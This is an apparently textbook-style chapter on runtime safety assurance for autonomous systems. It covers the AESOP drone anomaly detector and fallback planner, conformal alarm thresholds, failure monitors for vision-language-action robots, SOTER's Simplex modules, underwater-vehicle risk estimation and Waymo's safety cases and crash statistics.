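The burning roof is an unfamiliar input, but no component produces a wrong output, and the drone might even complete its landing. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL* that some robots also fail when nothing in view looks unusual. An alarm that responds only to unfamiliar inputs would miss some failures and interrupt a lot of harmless work. AESOP deals with the interruptions by having a fast detector flag unfamiliar scenes and a slower language model decide whether they matter.

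### Comparing a scene with past experience

The fast detector works in four steps:

1. An object detector called OWL-ViT lists what the camera sees and where, such as "on the red box".
2. Software inserts the list into a standard text that describes the drone and its task.
3. A small language model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
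4. The detector compares this embedding with stored ones from earlier, uneventful flights.

In the simplest version, the anomaly score of a new embedding $e$ depends on the closest stored embedding $e_i$:

$$s(e) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e}{\|e_i\|\,\|e\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the alarm threshold is −0.95, a scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.97 scores −0.97 and passes. A scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.90 scores −0.90, which is above the threshold, so it triggers the alarm.

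Because the text describes where things are, the detector can flag a familiar object in the wrong place. In the real flights, the stored data included drones on the ground, but a drone on the landing pad still triggered the alarm.

On the drone's own computer, the object detector and the small language model MPNet together took about 0.05 seconds. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the drone reached over the internet, took 3.1 seconds on average to reason through a scene, and GPT-4 took 19. A drone's path planner typically makes 10 plans a second and its flight controller makes 200 corrections a second, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026). A drone would therefore make about 30 plans and 600 corrections while it waited for GPT-3.5.

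### Keeping the fallbacks open

After an alarm, the language model receives a description of the scene and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field. Its output is either to continue or to use one of the fallbacks. The drone keeps moving while the model runs, so the selected fallback may no longer be possible by the time the model finishes.

AESOP's planner uses model predictive control, which plans a path several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. It plans one path to the goal and one to each available fallback. If $u^0$ stands for the commands on the path to the goal and $u^i$ and $u^j$ for those on any two fallback paths, the planner requires

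$$u^i_t = u^0_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad u^i_{t+k} = u^j_{t+k}\ \text{ for } 0 \le k \le K$$

where $K$ is the longest expected wait. The first condition means that the drone can take its next step towards the goal without giving up the fallbacks. The second makes all the fallback paths identical until the answer arrives. When the alarm sounds, the drone follows this shared stretch, and every fallback on the list is still within reach at the end of it.

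Suppose a drone flying at 2.5 m/s has to turn within the next 5 metres to reach a field. If it continues normally during a 3-second wait, it travels 7.5 metres and can no longer reach it. AESOP's planner would have to find a 3-second path that keeps the field and the other fallbacks reachable, which usually means slowing down.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone stays within its limits and reaches the chosen fallback in a fixed time. The proof assumes that at least one fallback is reachable at the start, that the drone moves as modelled, that it can stay safely in each fallback region, and that the answer arrives within the waiting limit $K$. It does not cover whether the alarm sounds or the language model chooses well. The waiting limit is only approximate. For the real drone, the researchers timed 500 queries and set $K$ to 4.3 seconds, which about one answer in 20 would exceed,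 though none did in the flights.

### How well it worked

The researchers first tested the fast detector on written descriptions of scenes. In the hardest set, 18,400 scenes for an air taxi, it classified 93 per cent correctly with MPNet and 94 per cent with Mistral, a larger language model. GPT-4 classified 75 per cent correctly when it answered directly and 86 per cent when it reasoned step by step. However, the fast detector had stored examples of almost every normal object and situation, while GPT-4 had only a short description of the task, so the result shows the value of a good record of normal operation more than the superiority of small models.

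They also tested whether language models could tell dangerous anomalies from harmless ones in the air taxi scenes.

| Language model | Intervened when dangerous | Intervened when harmless | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% | 90% |

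The most accurate model dismissed 11 per cent of the dangers. The real drone used GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning, which dismissed 18 per cent in this test. The drone responds only to dangers that both stages catch, so if a fast detector catches 95 per cent and the language model recognises 89 per cent of those, the drone responds to about 85 per cent.

A separate test compared AESOP's planner with two baselines in 500 simulated flights, each with a dangerous anomaly. A planner that looked for a fallback path only after the language model had answered reached the chosen fallback in 15 per cent of flights. One that kept fallback paths ready but did not account for the wait for an answer reached it in 23 per cent, and AESOP reached it in all 500. This is good evidence that planning for the delay matters. But reaching the chosen fallback counted as success whether or not it was the right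 choice, and the proof already implied that AESOP would succeed in a simulation that met its assumptions.

In the hardware demonstrations, a drone tried to land on a red box and did so normally when the box was clear. It diverted to a blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and to a holding zone when drones occupied both. When it saw an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, it slowed down, waited for the language model's answer and then landed as planned. These flights show that the parts can work together in real time, but they are too few to give a success rate. An external motion-capture system tracked the drone's position, so the flights did not test whether the drone could do this with only its own sensors.

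The accuracies and delays come from language models released in 2023 or earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The planning method is less dated, because engineers can use it with any model whose response time they can limit.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Sinha and colleagues usually set the threshold so that 95 per cent of the stored normal scenes would pass. For the real drone, they chose a threshold that caught at least 90 per cent of a set of staged anomalies. Neither choice guarantees how well the threshold will work on new scenes. Conformal prediction, a statistical method they suggest for future work, can guarantee a limit on the rate of false alarms.

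Suppose engineers have the scores of 99 normal runs and accept false alarms in at most 5 per cent of new normal runs. They sort the scores and set the threshold at the 95th smallest. To see why this works, add the score of the next normal run, which makes 100. If that run is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, and the chance of that is 5 in 100. In general, with $n$ scores and a false-alarm limit of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

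$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 5 per cent limit needs at least 19 scores, because with fewer the formula asks for a rank higher than $n$.

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. With any one set, the true rate could easily be 3 or 7 per cent. If engineers applied the 5 per cent limit to single images and the monitor checked ten a second, it would give a false alarm every two seconds on average. They can avoid this by using only the highest score from each run, so that the limit applies to whole runs.

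The method depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 runs would not change how probable the results are. This assumption fails if the 99 runs took place in daylight and the next one takes place at night. AESOP's driving tests show how much a change in conditions can matter, although their threshold was not conformal. One version of the detector compared camera images directly, using an image model called CLIP. It raised false alarms on 5 per cent of normal images when its records included the test routes, but on 57 per cent when they did not, because the new roads looked different.

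Even when exchangeability holds, the limit does not apply to missed dangers, because the calculation uses only normal runs. A monitor that ignored the camera and drew a random number for each run would meet the 5 per cent limit exactly but miss 95 per cent of the dangers.

### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

Recent work applies these ideas to vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup upright", into robot movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models succeed in 80–90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60 per cent at new ones. These robots are meant to take on new tasks, so treating everything unfamiliar as a failure would make them useless.

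SAFE is a small network that uses the larger model's internal signals to estimate how likely the robot is to fail. Gu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed runs, then tested it on new tasks. They measured the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, which is 50 per cent for random guessing. In simulation, the better of two versions averaged 78 per cent. On a real robot arm, with 780 runs across 13 tasks, no method did better than 64 per cent on the new tasks.

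SAFE set its threshold by conformal prediction, using successful runs of familiar tasks. On three of the five benchmarks, it raised more false alarms on new tasks than the limit allowed, probably because those tasks broke conformal prediction's exchangeability assumption. *FailureSpot* (2026) also calibrates on successful runs of familiar tasks, so its false-alarm limit depends on the same assumption.

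VLA-FAIL works without examples of failure. It measures how far the model's internal signals are from those in its training data, and whether successive plans match. These models typically plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If one plan puts the gripper 30 centimetres to the right half a second from now, and the next puts it 22 centimetres to the right at that same moment, the plans differ by 8 centimetres. One mismatch may be a harmless change of plan, but repeated mismatches suggest that the robot is in trouble.

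Seligmann and colleagues tested this on six real tasks with two models, using about 80 runs for each combination. They scored each detector on how many failures it caught and how many of its alarms were correct, across all possible thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

| Task and model | Disagreement between plans | Unfamiliar signals | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
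| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Mixer, X-VLA | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Disagreement between plans revealed jerky movements, while unfamiliar signals were better at revealing a robot that kept retrying the same action. Combining the two protects against relying on the wrong one, but a poor signal can weaken a good one, as it did in the kitchen task. Combining them added only 1–2 per cent to the models' response time.

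Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set a limit on missed failures as well as false alarms. They calibrate on both successful and failed runs, and a failure counts as caught only if the alarm comes before it or just as it begins. They look for a threshold that satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\text{false-alarm rate} \le \alpha \ \text{ and }\ \text{early detection rate} \ge \beta\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

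If the scores of successful and failed runs overlap too much, no threshold meets both targets. In the trials where the method certified a threshold, both targets held every time, while the other detectors met both in 57–71 per cent of trials. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86 per cent of the trials with a certified threshold, compared with at most 21 per cent for the other detectors. This is a clear improvement, but a guarantee that can fail in more than half of trials is weak. The method also needs examples of failed runs that resemble future failures, and engineers cannot collect these for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

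Even a monitor that meets both targets can give mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose one run in 100 fails, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of failures but raises false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs. In 1,000 runs it gives 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also calculate a bound on the probability that an alarm is correct.

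### Does the monitor share the robot's weaknesses?

A common objection to learned monitors is that they may fail in the same situations as the systems they check. Suppose a robot misses one hazard in 100 and its monitor misses one in ten. If the errors are independent, both miss one hazard in 1,000. But if the monitor misses nine out of ten of the hazards that the robot misses, both miss nine in 1,000, which is only slightly better than the ten in 1,000 that the robot misses without a monitor.

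AESOP's driving tests support the objection. The fast detector using Mistral was 94 per cent accurate with corrected lists of the objects in view, but only 70 per cent accurate with the lists that OWL-ViT actually produced. The simulated images differed from the photographs on which OWL-ViT was trained, so it might do better on real roads. But on the real drone, both the fast detector and the language model relied on OWL-ViT's descriptions, so neither would detect a fire that it missed. SAFE and VLA-FAIL read the signals of the model they monitor. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instructions, because its signals and plans may look normal.

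One reply is to give the monitor independent sensors. The best evidence for this in the earlier cases is Volvo's factory braking system, which prevented most of the simulated Tempe crashes. But those simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they don't show how often the two systems would fail together in practice. Separate sensors also help more with missed objects than with semantic failures. A second laser scanner would measure a burning roof as accurately as the first, but neither would reveal that landing there was dangerous.

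Another reply is to use a different kind of model, such as CLIP, which works directly from the image and so avoids OWL-ViT's mistakes. On familiar routes, CLIP caught 86 per cent of the anomalies, compared with 40 per cent for two conventional detectors attached to the car's own object detector. This suggests that a different model can detect what the first one misses, but CLIP's false alarms on new routes show that it has weaknesses too. VLA-FAIL is weaker evidence for this reply because its two signals come from the same model.

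Conservative fallbacks have the best experimental support, though only in simulation. Slowing down after an alarm kept AESOP's fallbacks available. It also makes false alarms less disruptive, so engineers can set a more sensitive threshold. But a fallback does nothing if the alarm never sounds. Seligmann and colleagues say that robots working around people cannot rely on VLA-FAIL's predictions alone for safety.

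## SOTER and an underwater vehicle: software that carries safety checks into operation

A fallback also fails if the software that triggers it runs too late. The warehouse robot's proof holds only if the software makes a decision at least every 0.2 seconds. If the processor is busy with camera images and one decision comes after 0.5 seconds, a robot that began accelerating at the last moment the distance test allows would hit the box at about 2.1 m/s, even though the formula is correct and the brakes work.

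A correct design can also fail in other ways once it is implemented in software. Messages between programs may arrive late. Engineers may depend on a third-party autopilot that they cannot fully check. Two components that work well separately may send conflicting commands to the same motors. Testing often misses such faults because many appear only when the programs' steps run in a particular order, and two ten-step programs can interleave in 184,756 ways.

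*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework that deals with some of these problems. Programmers declare the safety requirement for each risky component, and the compiler generates the code that switches to a backup.

### The parts of a SOTER module

SOTER uses the Simplex architecture, like Auto GCAS, but gives each risky component its own switch. A single switch would need one backup for the whole robot, which would be very hard to design and verify. Each module has a main controller, a verified backup, and a decision module that chooses between them every $\Delta$ seconds. Each module also has a safe set and, inside it, a smaller "return set" where the main controller may take over again.

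At each check, the decision module tests whether any commands from the main controller could take the robot outside the safe set within the next $2\Delta$ seconds. If so, the backup takes over. The first $\Delta$ covers the wait until the next check, and the second covers the wait until the backup runs, because the backup is a separate program with its own schedule. For a warehouse robot at 2 m/s with $\Delta = 0.2$ seconds, looking ahead $2\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$ raises the required gap from 1.63 to 2.32 metres.

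The guarantee depends on these conditions:

1. Both controllers run at least once every $\Delta$ seconds.
2. Both controllers use the same outputs, so that one can replace the other.
3. Under the backup, a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it.
4. Under the backup, the robot eventually reaches the return set and stays there for at least $\Delta$ seconds.
5. From the return set, no commands can take the robot out of the safe set within $2\Delta$ seconds.

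The fourth condition is not necessary for safety, but it prevents the backup from keeping control for ever. For example, if a warehouse robot's backup could only brake, and the robot stopped less than 12 centimetres from the box, the backup could never return control. It would also need to be able to reverse.

Engineers need to know only how often the main controller runs, which outputs it uses and what range of commands it can send. But they must establish the last three conditions with separate tools, and Desai and colleagues used two that rely on reachability analysis.

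Modules can work together, each keeping its own guarantee, if they share no programs and no two of them control the same output. This rule prevents two modules from sending conflicting commands to the same motors, but it doesn't coordinate when they switch. If one module's backup is safe only while another module is also using its backup, the programmer needs a further mechanism, which Desai and colleagues leave to future work.

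### 104 hours of simulated flight

The main test was a drone that patrolled a simulated city, with three modules.

| Module | Main controller | What the module must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Path planning | A third-party planner with deliberately inserted bugs | A planned path that runs into an obstacle |
| Path following | A third-party autopilot | Straying from the path into an obstacle |
| Battery | A program that passes on the current flight plan | Running out of charge in the air |

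The battery module's safety test is simple. Suppose landing from the greatest permitted height takes 15 per cent of the charge, and the drone can use at most 1 per cent in $2\Delta$ seconds. The backup then starts to land the drone when the charge falls below 16 per cent. The patrol cannot resume until the charge is above 85 per cent.

On a short course, the drone took 10 seconds with the autopilot alone, but it sometimes overshot turns and hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 with the SOTER module, so switching between the two avoided most of the slowdown.

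The researchers then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres. Backups took over and prevented a potential failure 109 times, and the main controllers were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched to the backup, but the operating system had not run the backup in time.

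The crashes don't contradict the theorem, because the first condition was false. But Desai and colleagues conclude that SOTER ensures safety, which is too strong for the version they tested. If the crashes are not counted among the 109 successful takeovers, the backup came too late in about a quarter of the emergencies. They report no matching run without SOTER, so the number of crashes it prevented is uncertain. They believe a real-time operating system, which is designed to run programs by their deadlines, would avoid these crashes, but they had not tested one.

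The setting was also easy because there was no wind and the drone had a map of every obstacle, none of which moved. Engineers must still trust the position estimates, the model of the drone's motion, the backup and the generated code. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) adapted the framework to the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that carries messages between a robot's programs. Many developers already use ROS, so this makes SOTER easier to adopt. Their tests with several patrolling robots also took place in simulation.

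### Missed deadlines and shared processors

SOTER's crashes support the argument in *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) that engineers should assure a system across three layers: the functional layer (the algorithms), the software that runs them and the hardware underneath. An assumption in one layer becomes a requirement on the layers below. If a control algorithm needs a decision every 0.2 seconds, the software has to schedule it that often and the processor has to finish it in time.

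One way to connect the layers is to specify how many deadlines a program may miss. Under an $(m,k)$ constraint, it may miss at most $m$ deadlines in any $k$ consecutive runs. This is more realistic than forbidding all misses, since many controllers can tolerate an occasional miss, and stricter than limiting the average, because it prevents many misses in a row.

| Decisions missed in a row | Longest time between decisions | Gap needed at 2 m/s |
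|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 s | 1.63 m |
| 1 | 0.4 s | 2.32 m |
| 2 | 0.6 s | 3.07 m |
| 4 | 1.0 s | 4.75 m |

If the software misses two decisions in ten, the robot needs 2.32 metres when the misses are separated but 3.07 metres when they are consecutive. Similarly, in their experiments, Zhu and colleagues could often prove a controller safe if several successful runs followed each miss, but proofs became much harder when misses could be consecutive.

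Safety depends on the slowest case, so making software faster on average doesn't solve the problem. One of their methods, for example, saves a lot of computing by skipping more than 80 per cent of video frames, but that doesn't guarantee the slowest case is fast enough. Running a controller more often usually improves control, but it also adds to the processor's load and may cause more missed deadlines.

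Isolation means preventing a fault in one component from disabling another. SOTER's proof holds for any command the main controller sends within the expected range, but not if the main controller uses so much processor time that the backup can't run. Separate computers can remove that danger. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a firefighting drone with a separate small computer for its water pump and nozzle. It also describes a design for a nuclear inspection robot that goes further, requiring the safety system to be physically separate from the control system. But extra hardware adds weight, cost and complexity, and two computers can still fail together if they share a power supply or a sensor.

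The case for considering all three layers is strong, because the SOTER drone crashed even with ideal information about obstacles. But each method covers only part of the problem, and Zhu and colleagues call their work "initial efforts". A proof about timing applies only to the software and processor it describes, so a new processor may require new analysis.

### An underwater vehicle that follows pipes

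Researchers in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme combined several kinds of evidence for one machine, a low-cost underwater vehicle called BlueROV. It has to follow a pipe or cable along the seabed while avoiding obstacles. It has no satellite positioning, currents push it around, and its sonar gives sparse and infrequent information.

According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the researchers verified some aspects of the closed loop, as well as neural networks that label the parts of a sonar image. Other components monitor the vehicle during operation, manage its battery and respond to faults. The researchers linked these measures to the mission's hazards in diagrams and a safety case.

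They also used online reachability, which recalculates during the mission where the vehicle could go next. Suppose the vehicle moves through the water at 1 m/s and the current could be up to 0.5 m/s in either direction along its path. In 10 seconds it could travel between 5 and 15 metres. If recent measurements show that the current is pushing it forward at 0.1 to 0.2 m/s, the range narrows to between 11 and 12 metres. A calculation made before the mission would have to allow for the wider range throughout, which might rule out useful routes. The narrower range is safe to use only if the measurements are right and the current doesn't change sooner than expected.

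### Turning a hazard diagram into a changing risk

Engineers usually estimate risks before a vehicle operates. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) updates the estimate during operation, using a bow-tie diagram. The diagram shows threats on the left, a "top event" at which control of the hazard is lost in the middle, and consequences on the right. Between these are barriers, which are measures that may stop one event from leading to the next.

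For the BlueROV, the threat is an obstacle closer than 30 metres, the top event is an obstacle closer than 5 metres, and the consequence is a collision. Suppose threats occur at a rate $r$, an avoidance manoeuvre prevents the top event with probability $p_1$, and a last-moment recovery prevents a collision with probability $p_2$. The collision rate $\lambda$ and the chance of at least one collision in time $t$ are

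$$\lambda = r(1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here is an invented example with one threat every two minutes.

| Vehicle's condition | Avoidance works | Recovery works | Collisions per minute | Chance of collision in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 10% |
| One weak thruster | 70% | 60% | 0.06 | 45% |
| Weak thruster, after adjustment | 80% | 70% | 0.03 | 26% |

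*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a later use of ReSonAte in which lookup tables hold the probabilities. Runtime monitors determine which row applies. If the risk exceeds a set limit, the software can mark the matching claim in the safety case as no longer valid and start a fallback, such as bringing the vehicle to the surface.

The probabilities come from simulation. To measure one barrier, engineers simulate only the threat it is meant to stop and count how often it fails. With $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the estimated success rate is

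$$1 - \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

For example, 29 failures in 100 trials give an estimate of 71 per cent. The extra terms keep the estimate below 100 per cent even when a barrier has not failed yet, so no failures in 100 trials give 99 per cent. But a well-developed vehicle may fail so rarely that random simulations reveal little about its barriers.

The calculation also assumes that the barriers fail independently. If the recovery failed whenever the avoidance manoeuvre did, the healthy vehicle's chance of a collision in 10 minutes would be 39 per cent instead of 10.

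Hartsell and colleagues used 350 simulated scenarios to estimate the BlueROV's probabilities. In one demonstration, a thruster's efficiency fell to 60 per cent. ReSonAte's estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its six thrusters. The estimate responded sensibly to the fault, but the researchers had not finished checking the accuracy of such estimates against collisions over a large number of runs.

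Better evidence comes from a simulated car. Across 608 runs, those with higher estimated risk tended to have more collisions, and the changing estimate fitted the results much better than a single average rate. However, ReSonAte overestimated the risk when it predicted more than one collision a minute. The car also crashed often, averaging 0.83 collisions a minute, so the result may not carry over to vehicles that rarely crash.

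Monitoring also takes time. The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car moving at 10 m/s travels about 24 centimetres in the shorter time and more than 2 metres in the longer one. Unless engineers run the monitors separately or speed them up, adding them could invalidate a proof that relied on quick decisions.

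### From 20 requirements to proofs and monitors

ReSonAte's monitors check for faults. Other monitors check written requirements directly, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project that uses them for removing debris from orbit. A spacecraft with a camera, a robotic arm and a gripper has to find a suitable point on a piece of debris, grasp it there without causing a collision and pull the debris closer.

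The software for grasping already existed when the researchers began to verify it. They first modelled the hardware and software, then wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a tool that accepts a restricted form of English and gives each sentence an exact meaning in terms of time. The requirements covered such things as valid camera data, the choice of grasping point, collisions and the force of the grip. A requirement of this kind might be "whenever the gripper touches the target, the force shall stay below 5 newtons", which corresponds to

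$$\Box\,(\text{contact} \rightarrow \text{force} < 5)$$

The researchers used two tools to check the system against the requirements. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for static checks, which prove properties of code without running it. A static check could prove, for instance, that a selection function always returns one of the points the camera measured. They used ROSMonitoring for runtime monitors, which compare the messages between programs with the requirements. A monitor is better for checking a limit on force, because the force depends on how the real gripper and target behave.

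The monitors detected faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. Tests on a physical rig also showed that some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation did not match the limits of the real hardware. For example, a simulated gripper might apply exactly the force that the software commands, while a real one applies too much. A monitor would detect the excess force only if the force sensor measured it correctly.

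Verifying software after it is written is useful for robots already in service, but it can be awkward because engineers have to work out which part of the code is responsible for each requirement, and a proof about one function gives little assurance about the rest of the robot. The researchers found that dividing the software into clear modules was central to making this approach work.

### When the software changes

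After a software update, engineers may have to renew some of their safety evidence, depending on what it covered. Under SOTER, they can replace the main controller without a new proof if the new controller uses the same outputs, stays within the expected range of commands and doesn't delay the backup. If they changed the backup or the motors, they would usually have to repeat the reachability analysis. With ReSonAte, retraining the network that steers a vehicle could change how often a barrier works, so engineers would need to rerun the simulations.

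*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that updating safety cases is mostly manual, expensive and error-prone. The survey also found that methods for judging the effect of a change tend to overestimate it, so engineers may repeat work unnecessarily.

They propose linking each claim in a safety case to the model, proof or monitor that supports it, along with an estimate of the time or effort needed to renew that evidence. After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which to renew first based on the work required and the claim's importance to safety. For example, a new battery program on the BlueROV might invalidate the claim that the vehicle surfaces before running out of power but leave the evidence for its sonar networks intact. A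 computer could repeat easy proofs automatically, while people would review more difficult claims.

Most of this is still a plan. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part, which they illustrate with a nuclear inspection robot. Their software rewrites the matching part of the safety case when results change in PRISM, the probability tool used for TaxiNet. Engineers still have to link results from the other verification tool by hand. Automatic rewriting saves clerical work, but it can't check whether the model still describes the updated robot.

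Language models may eventually help write safety cases, though even a fluent argument would still need valid evidence. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) includes the BlueROV's safety case in a data set for research on filling in standard argument patterns.

The tools for all these tasks also work poorly together. In the roadmap in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, workshop participants estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to develop tools that exchange results easily and to automatically generate monitors for systems that change during operation. SOTER's compiler already generates a simpler kind of monitor, a decision module for each component, but programmers still have to supply the safe sets and the tests for switching.

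## Waymo: deciding when driverless taxis are safe enough

A company that runs driverless taxis has to weigh the evidence from all its proofs, tests and monitors to decide whether the cars may carry passengers. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, makes this decision for each new version of its software. It has nearly 4,000 vehicles in more than 10 American cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). It also publishes its driverless mileage, which no other American operator does, so outsiders can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

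### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, an argument connects the claim that a system is acceptably safe to the evidence for it. Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. It has a symbol for each part of the argument. A small case for the warehouse robot might contain these parts:

| GSN element | Content |
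|---|---|
| Top goal (the claim) | The robot does not hit boxes lying in the aisle |
| Context | Dry floor, speeds up to 2 m/s |
| Assumption | The boxes do not move |
| Strategy (the argument) | Show that the robot senses the box, decides in time and brakes hard enough |
| Goal for sensing | The scanner measures the gap to within 5 centimetres |
| Solution (the evidence) | Tests of the scanner on 500 boxes |
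| Goal for deciding | The software accelerates only if the gap passes the distance test |
| Solution | The proof in KeYmaera and a log of decision times |
| Goal for braking | The brakes slow the robot by at least 2 m/s² |
| Solution | Brake tests on the warehouse floor |

A reviewer can question the evidence, for example by asking whether the 500 boxes included any black ones, which reflect laser light poorly. The reviewer can also question the strategy, because all three lower goals could be true and the top one still false. For instance, a scanner might accurately measure the gap to every box it detects but miss some boxes.

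UL 4600, a standard that Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, requires developers of autonomous products to write a safety case. It lists topics and hazards that the case must address, but largely leaves the choice of tests and the level of acceptable risk to the developer. Developers therefore conform by producing a complete argument that others can review, rather than by passing a driving test.

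Few companies publish their safety cases in full, but researchers have published one for SMIRK, an experimental emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians with a neural network. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, followed a method called AMLAS, which asks for evidence at each stage of a learned component's development:

- **Requirements:** why the car will brake in time if the network performs as specified.
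- **Data:** why the training and test images represent the conditions of use.
- **Training:** why the developers chose this network and these settings.
- **Verification:** how the network performs on images that the developers kept back.
- **Deployment:** whether it still performs well inside the complete braking system.

The requirements connect the network's accuracy to the car's behaviour. Suppose a car travels at 14 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². It covers 7 metres before braking and 14 while braking, so the network must detect a pedestrian at least 21 metres away. A high average accuracy on test images would be little use if most of the misses were just beyond that distance. SMIRK's safety case is a good example of the form such evidence takes. But SMIRK runs in a simulator under a narrow set of conditions, so the case provides little evidence about whether a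 similar network would be safe on a road.

### How Waymo approves new software

Waymo's stated goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from the car industry's safety standards. In 2023 Francesca Favaro and her colleagues at Waymo described how the company argues that it has met this goal. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the method. Waymo looks for hazards in separate layers of the system and sets acceptance criteria for each. It then checks whether the criteria cover every aspect of risk it considers essential, and reviews whether the argument and evidence are credible.

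According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, which presents the company's crash data, the layers are the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. For example, a brake might fail (architecture), the vehicle might misjudge a turn (behaviour), or remote staff might make a mistake (operation). Waymo evaluates each candidate release against the criteria, then uses its approval guidelines to decide whether the release is ready. The safety case supports a separate review of whether this process is appropriate.

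Much of the evidence has to come from simulation and test driving, because a new software release has no driving record. Waymo compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. This is a harder standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. In another test, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights would avoid many of these crashes, so the first result is less impressive than it sounds. Reconstructions of human crashes also cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only the software would cause.

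After approval, Waymo monitors whether its cars meet the measures it used to make the decision, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Outsiders can repeat part of this monitoring, but very little of the earlier steps.

| Outsiders can inspect | Outsiders cannot inspect |
|---|---|
| The general method for approving a release | The documents for a particular release |
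| Reports of crashes to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA | The full simulation and test results behind an approval |
| Driverless miles in each area | The specific requirements for removing the human driver |
| Data and methods for the comparison with humans | The internal debate over borderline cases |

*Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) notes that there are no published release documents and no specific requirements for moving from test tracks to roads or for removing the safety driver. Waymo has good commercial reasons to keep some of this private, but as a result, the public evidence for a release is mainly the crash record of earlier releases.

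### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are what people most want to know about, but they are too rare to give early evidence. Suppose crashes of some kind happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet's rate is no higher than $\lambda$, after a record with no such crashes, this chance must be at most 5 per cent:

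$$e^{-\lambda n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Human drivers in the US averaged roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the early 2010s. To show that it is no worse, the fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death, about 435 million with one death, or about 580 million with two. If its true rate were 20 per cent lower than the human rate, it would typically need around 5 billion miles to demonstrate a difference.

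Less severe crashes are more common, so researchers can get an answer from them much sooner. The lower three rates in this table are Waymo's estimates for human drivers on the streets where its taxis operate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such crash |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
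| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

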